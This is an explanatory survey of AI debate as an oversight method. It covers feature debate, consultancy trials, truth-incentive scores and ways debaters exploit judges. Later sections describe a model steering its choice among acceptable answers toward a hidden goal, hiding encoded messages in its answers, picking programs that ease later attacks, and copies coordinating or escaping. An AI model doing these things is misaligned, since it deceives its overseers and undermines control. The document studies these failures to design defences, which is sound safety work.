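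Kovařík and Carey use a simple game called feature debate to find out when the truth wins. The world is a long list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the correct answer is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on some of them. The debaters take turns revealing features, N each. They don't lie about the values, on the assumption that the opponent would point out a lie and the judge would check it. The MNIST game, in which the features are pixels, inspired this setup.

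The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how common each value is and updates them correctly, but ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to reveal. If the debaters answer a₁ and a₂, and the judge's final belief is f, the first debater's payoff is

|f − a₂| − |f − a₁|

A debater therefore does well by naming a number closer to the judge's final belief than its opponent's number. The formula doesn't include the true answer, so the truth matters only if the arguments bring the judge's belief close to it.

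### When the truth wins and when it loses

Feature debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if it passed all four of its inspections, and bridges in general pass each inspection 10% of the time, independently. This bridge passed all four, so the correct answer is 1. A debater with four turns can prove it. With three turns, it can reveal only three passes, while its opponent talks about irrelevant features. The judge then gives the bridge a 10% chance of being safe. Both debaters can predict this, so both answer 0.1.

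Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs more arguments than the other. They describe two other kinds of question that cause trouble:

- In an unstable debate, the judge can't settle on an answer until the end. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features have the value 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The judge stays at 50% until it has seen every relevant feature. Unless one debater can reveal them all, the best answer is 0.5, which is always wrong.
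- In a debate with distracting evidence, a dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem with the correct answer. The honest debater then has to reveal an equally unlikely fact that resolves it. If each problem takes several turns to explain away, the honest debater runs out of time.

A similar imbalance may favor the unfounded criticisms that critics learned to make in the 2026 training experiments, since making an accusation often takes fewer words than answering it.

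Debate is more predictable when each argument is an independent piece of evidence, as with answers from separate survey respondents. Each argument then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, whatever the order. The best answer for both debaters is the judge's belief after hearing the N strongest arguments from each side.

That belief can still be far from the truth. Suppose that ten facts each double the odds that a claim is true, and three facts each divide the odds by four. A judge who started at even odds and heard all thirteen would think the claim 94% likely. With three turns per side, the judge would end at 11%, because the side with many weak arguments could use only three of them. The judge would reach 50% with six turns per side and 94% with ten.

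Kovařík and Carey also suggest a warning sign that doesn't require an answer key. Developers can reverse the speaking order and see how much the result changes. If the judge ends at 30% in one order and 70% in the other, any answer between those two is optimal, so at least one optimal answer is 20 or more points from the truth. But an unchanged result doesn't show that the debaters' answers are accurate. In the bridge example, the judge ends at 10% in either order, and both debaters are wrong.

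The judge in this model is better than any real one, because its starting beliefs are accurate. According to the paper, a biased judge might make these failures the norm rather than the exception. Real debaters might also find arguments that the model leaves out, such as threats and bribes, which work as long as the judge believes them.

### Trials with chosen positions

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested how judges respond to the answer a model prefers. They compared open debate, in which a second model opposes that answer, with open consultancy, which has no opposing model.

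Under consultancy, the judge was about equally likely to accept the model's choice whether it was right or wrong. Under debate, the judge accepted correct choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

This advantage didn't appear in overall judge accuracy, which was higher with open consultancy when the text was hidden and about the same for the two methods on the other questions. To see how this can happen, suppose a model chooses the correct answer to 84 of 100 questions.

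| | Correct choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Debate | 80% | 40% | 77% |

The judge is right equally often in both rows. But if its verdicts determined the rewards, consultancy would reward right and wrong answers at the same rate, while debate would reward right answers twice as often as wrong ones.

The researchers reused debates with assigned positions and counted an answer as "chosen" if the model gave it when asked the question directly, so no debater in these trials chose an answer in order to win. The results therefore show how judges handle a model's ordinary mistakes. A model trained to win could instead look for the mistakes the judge is least likely to catch.

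The questions also had only two options, so whenever the model chose wrongly, its opponent was defending the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues suggested a version in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same answer. In 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested a similar setup with two proposers, and debate usually made the verdicts less accurate.

### Measuring whether the truth pays

Judge accuracy can mislead when models choose their answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show this with an extreme case they call OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In their tests on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore look very accurate, although it provides no oversight.

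Their agent score difference avoids this problem by comparing the model's score for arguing for a true answer with its score for arguing for a false one. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the model argues for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 when the model argues for that. The difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to one. Under OpenTrust, both are 1 and the difference is zero.

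With B as the wrong answer, the original four-answer judge has a score of 0.41. The swapped judge has a score of −0.41, so a debater facing it does better by arguing for the false answer.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also model how a debater would respond to these incentives. If S is the score, the debater argues for the true answer with probability

e^(S/β) / (1 + e^(S/β))

A smaller β makes the debater respond more strongly to a difference in reward. With β = 1, the debater chooses the truth 60% of the time under the original judge and 40% under the swapped one. With β = 0.1, these figures become 98% and 2%. A debater that is better at pursuing reward will be more truthful if the score is positive and less truthful if it is negative.

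One experiment tested the score on 100 school mathematics problems with generated wrong answers. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the debaters were stronger models, some with calculators. The version of the score used was based on squared errors and runs from −2 to 2.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, without questions from the judge | 1.23 |
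| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate had the highest score, but its lead over the unaided judge was small. When the scores are converted to probabilities, the judge gave the true answer about 86% on average in the best version of debate and 81% on its own. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, which suggests that questioning a lone advocate made this judge easier to mislead.

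The researchers told the models which answer to defend, so the scores are reliable only if a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves like one that chose to. An average can also hide questions with negative scores, where lying is rewarded more than telling the truth. If the score were 1.5 on 95% of questions and −0.5 on the rest, the average would be 1.4, but a model that always chose the answer with the higher reward would be wrong on 5% of questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work also examine the worst scores, because one piece of vulnerable code could be enough for a dangerous model to escape.

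### Vague answers

A debater can also make its answer harder to refute by making it less specific. In the original four-answer example, B beats A 40% of the time. If the debater says "B or C" and the judge adds up their appeal, the chance of beating A rises to 50%, although both answers are wrong.

Vagueness also lets a debater avoid objections. Suppose Bob recommends "somewhere warm" instead of Bali. When Alice says the passport won't arrive in time, Bob replies that he meant Florida. He hasn't broken the precommitment rule, because "somewhere warm" is still his answer.

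A debater can also shift the meaning of a term within an argument, as in the dispute about the primes "between 5 and 10". UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in its safety case sketch that cross-examination can expose this but the institute's newer design, prover-estimator debate, can't. In that design, one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The researchers hope to combine the two methods.

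Kovařík and Carey describe how specific claims help the judge. Two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can look at only one pixel. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it's a collar on a white cat. They keep adding detail until one contradicts itself or makes a claim about a single pixel, which the judge can check. A debater who had answered "a pet" could have avoided making such specific claims.

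The obvious defence is to require an answer precise enough to be wrong. Multiple-choice options and computer programs are already that precise, but a research report might need figures, dates and the conditions under which its advice would fail.

Requiring too much precision causes a different problem. A debater may have good evidence that a number lies between 40 and 60 without knowing the exact figure. If it has to give one, its critic can nearly always call the answer wrong. Scoring answers by their distance from the judge's final belief, as in feature debate, gives credit for being close. But it can also reward a debater for naming a safe middle value, such as 0.5 when the answer is either 0 or 1.

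### Near-copies

When a procedure collects a list of candidate answers, a debater may gain by submitting several versions of one answer. This can hurt the correct answer's chances in two ways.

A debater might be able to make an answer lose by adding a near-copy that divides its support. Suppose answer A has a strength of 9 and answer B has 6. A debater adds A′, which is the same as A except for a small mistake, and the judge's support for A splits evenly between the two. A and A′ now have a strength of 4.5 each, so B wins if the developer adopts the answer with the most support.

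Entering many versions of a wrong answer can also keep the right answer from winning a tournament. In a single-elimination tournament between A and fifteen versions of B, A has to win four matches in a row. If it has a 60% chance of winning each match, it wins the tournament 13% of the time. Changing the seeding doesn't help, because A meets a version of B in every round.

Merging the duplicates before the tournament would leave one debate between A and B, and A's chance would return to 60%. Merging is easy when the answers are options on a list but harder when they are programs, because two programs that give the same results on every test may still differ on an untested input. If A and A′ differ in this way, a developer who merges them and keeps A′ removes the correct answer before the debate starts.

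Limiting how many answers each proposer can submit also prevents flooding. If sixteen places are split equally among four proposers, each can fill at most four. However, this doesn't help if all four are copies of a model that makes the same mistake each time, as the two GPT-5-mini debaters usually did on ARC-AGI. The proposers need to be different enough for at least one to offer a different answer, and they shouldn't see each other's answers before submitting their own.

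### Many acceptable answers

When a question has many acceptable answers, a model can give a good one every time and still use its choice among them to pursue another goal. This is true even if the answers are precise and the judge is perfect.

In *Unexploitable search* (2025), Pfau and Irving give the example of asking a model which experiments to run next. The model might give sound advice each time, yet never mention the problems the researchers have overlooked. Similarly, a model writing software could choose working programs that make a later attack easier.

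A debater can also hide a message in its choices of answer. If each of 1,000 requests has eight equally good answers, each choice can encode three bits, for a total of 3,000 bits, or about 375 characters of text. A critic who examines one answer at a time has nothing to object to, because each answer is as good as its alternatives.

One remedy is to make the model choose at random among answers of similar quality. Training methods can reward randomness directly, but Pfau and Irving see two problems. The best random strategy is usually too hard to compute, and a model can appear more random by varying things that don't matter, such as variable names in a program.

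They propose a game instead:

1. Bob chooses a test that labels some answers "evil" and hides it from Alice.
2. Alice answers the question.
3. If Bob's test doesn't flag her answer, Alice wins.
4. If the test does flag it, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer of similar quality that passes the test.

Suppose a question has eight equally good answers and Bob's test flags one of them at random. If Alice also chooses at random, Bob wins one time in eight. If she always gives the same answer, Bob can learn to flag it and win every time. Alice doesn't know which pattern Bob will look for, so her best strategy is to choose at random.

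The safety argument also assumes that every harmful answer has a harmless one of similar quality near it. A program with a hidden flaw might meet this condition if someone could remove the flaw without making the program worse. Under this assumption, at least half of Alice's answers will be harmless if she chooses evenly among the good-quality answers.

That result assumes unlimited computing power, and rewarding randomness directly would produce the same strategy. Pfau and Irving hope their game will be more practical because Bob's tests can be based on short written prompts. A short prompt can easily describe programs that rely on a particular library, but not an arbitrary change of variable names. Alice would therefore have to vary features that people can describe, which are more likely to matter.

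In the online discussion of the proposal, a commenter objected that Bob could reverse the same kind of test to flag harmless answers. Alice might then have to give harmful answers up to half the time, even if she would otherwise never do so. A defender of the game replied that Bob would mostly use narrow tests about details unrelated to safety. The defender mainly hoped the game would stop Alice from pursuing the same hidden goal across many questions, and conceded that preventing nearly all harmful answers would require a very strong assumption, which probably doesn't hold for hidden weaknesses in code.

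The commenter preferred to penalise a model for answers that a capable person would be unlikely to give. This would discourage strange choices directly, but would require many examples from people and might limit a very capable model to human level.

UK AISI plans for the same risk by limiting what a model can carry over between tasks. In its sketch, the model works in an isolated datacentre that the developers reset after each task. UK AISI acknowledges that copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating.

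### Which defences have evidence behind them

Of the defences in this table, only precommitment appears to have had a controlled test.

| What the debater does | Defence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer when challenged | Precommitment | Raised judge accuracy in the MNIST game |
| Gives a vague answer | Required precision and cross-examination | Theory, but no known comparison of debates with and without these rules |
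| Submits near-copies | Merging duplicates | No known test in debate |
| Fills the list or repeats a shared mistake | Limits on submissions and independent proposers | No known test against debaters trained to exploit the list |
| Names a wrong answer that can beat a worse one | A "neither" verdict | Available in Elasky and Nakasako's experiment, but not compared with a forced choice |
| Uses acceptable answers to serve another goal | Pfau and Irving's game | No known test |

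In their post, Pfau and Irving suggest testing their game by training a model on code with security weaknesses, then training it further with the game and measuring whether the weaknesses return to their normal rate.

A "neither" verdict can take several forms. Kovařík and Carey mention letting the judge ignore a suspicious or uninformative debate. Prover-estimator debate gives no answer when small changes in the estimated probabilities would change the result. UK AISI considers this safe but less useful. Both require some reason to doubt the debate. But the judge in the swapped example finds B more convincing than any other answer, so it has little reason to reject B when both debaters name it.
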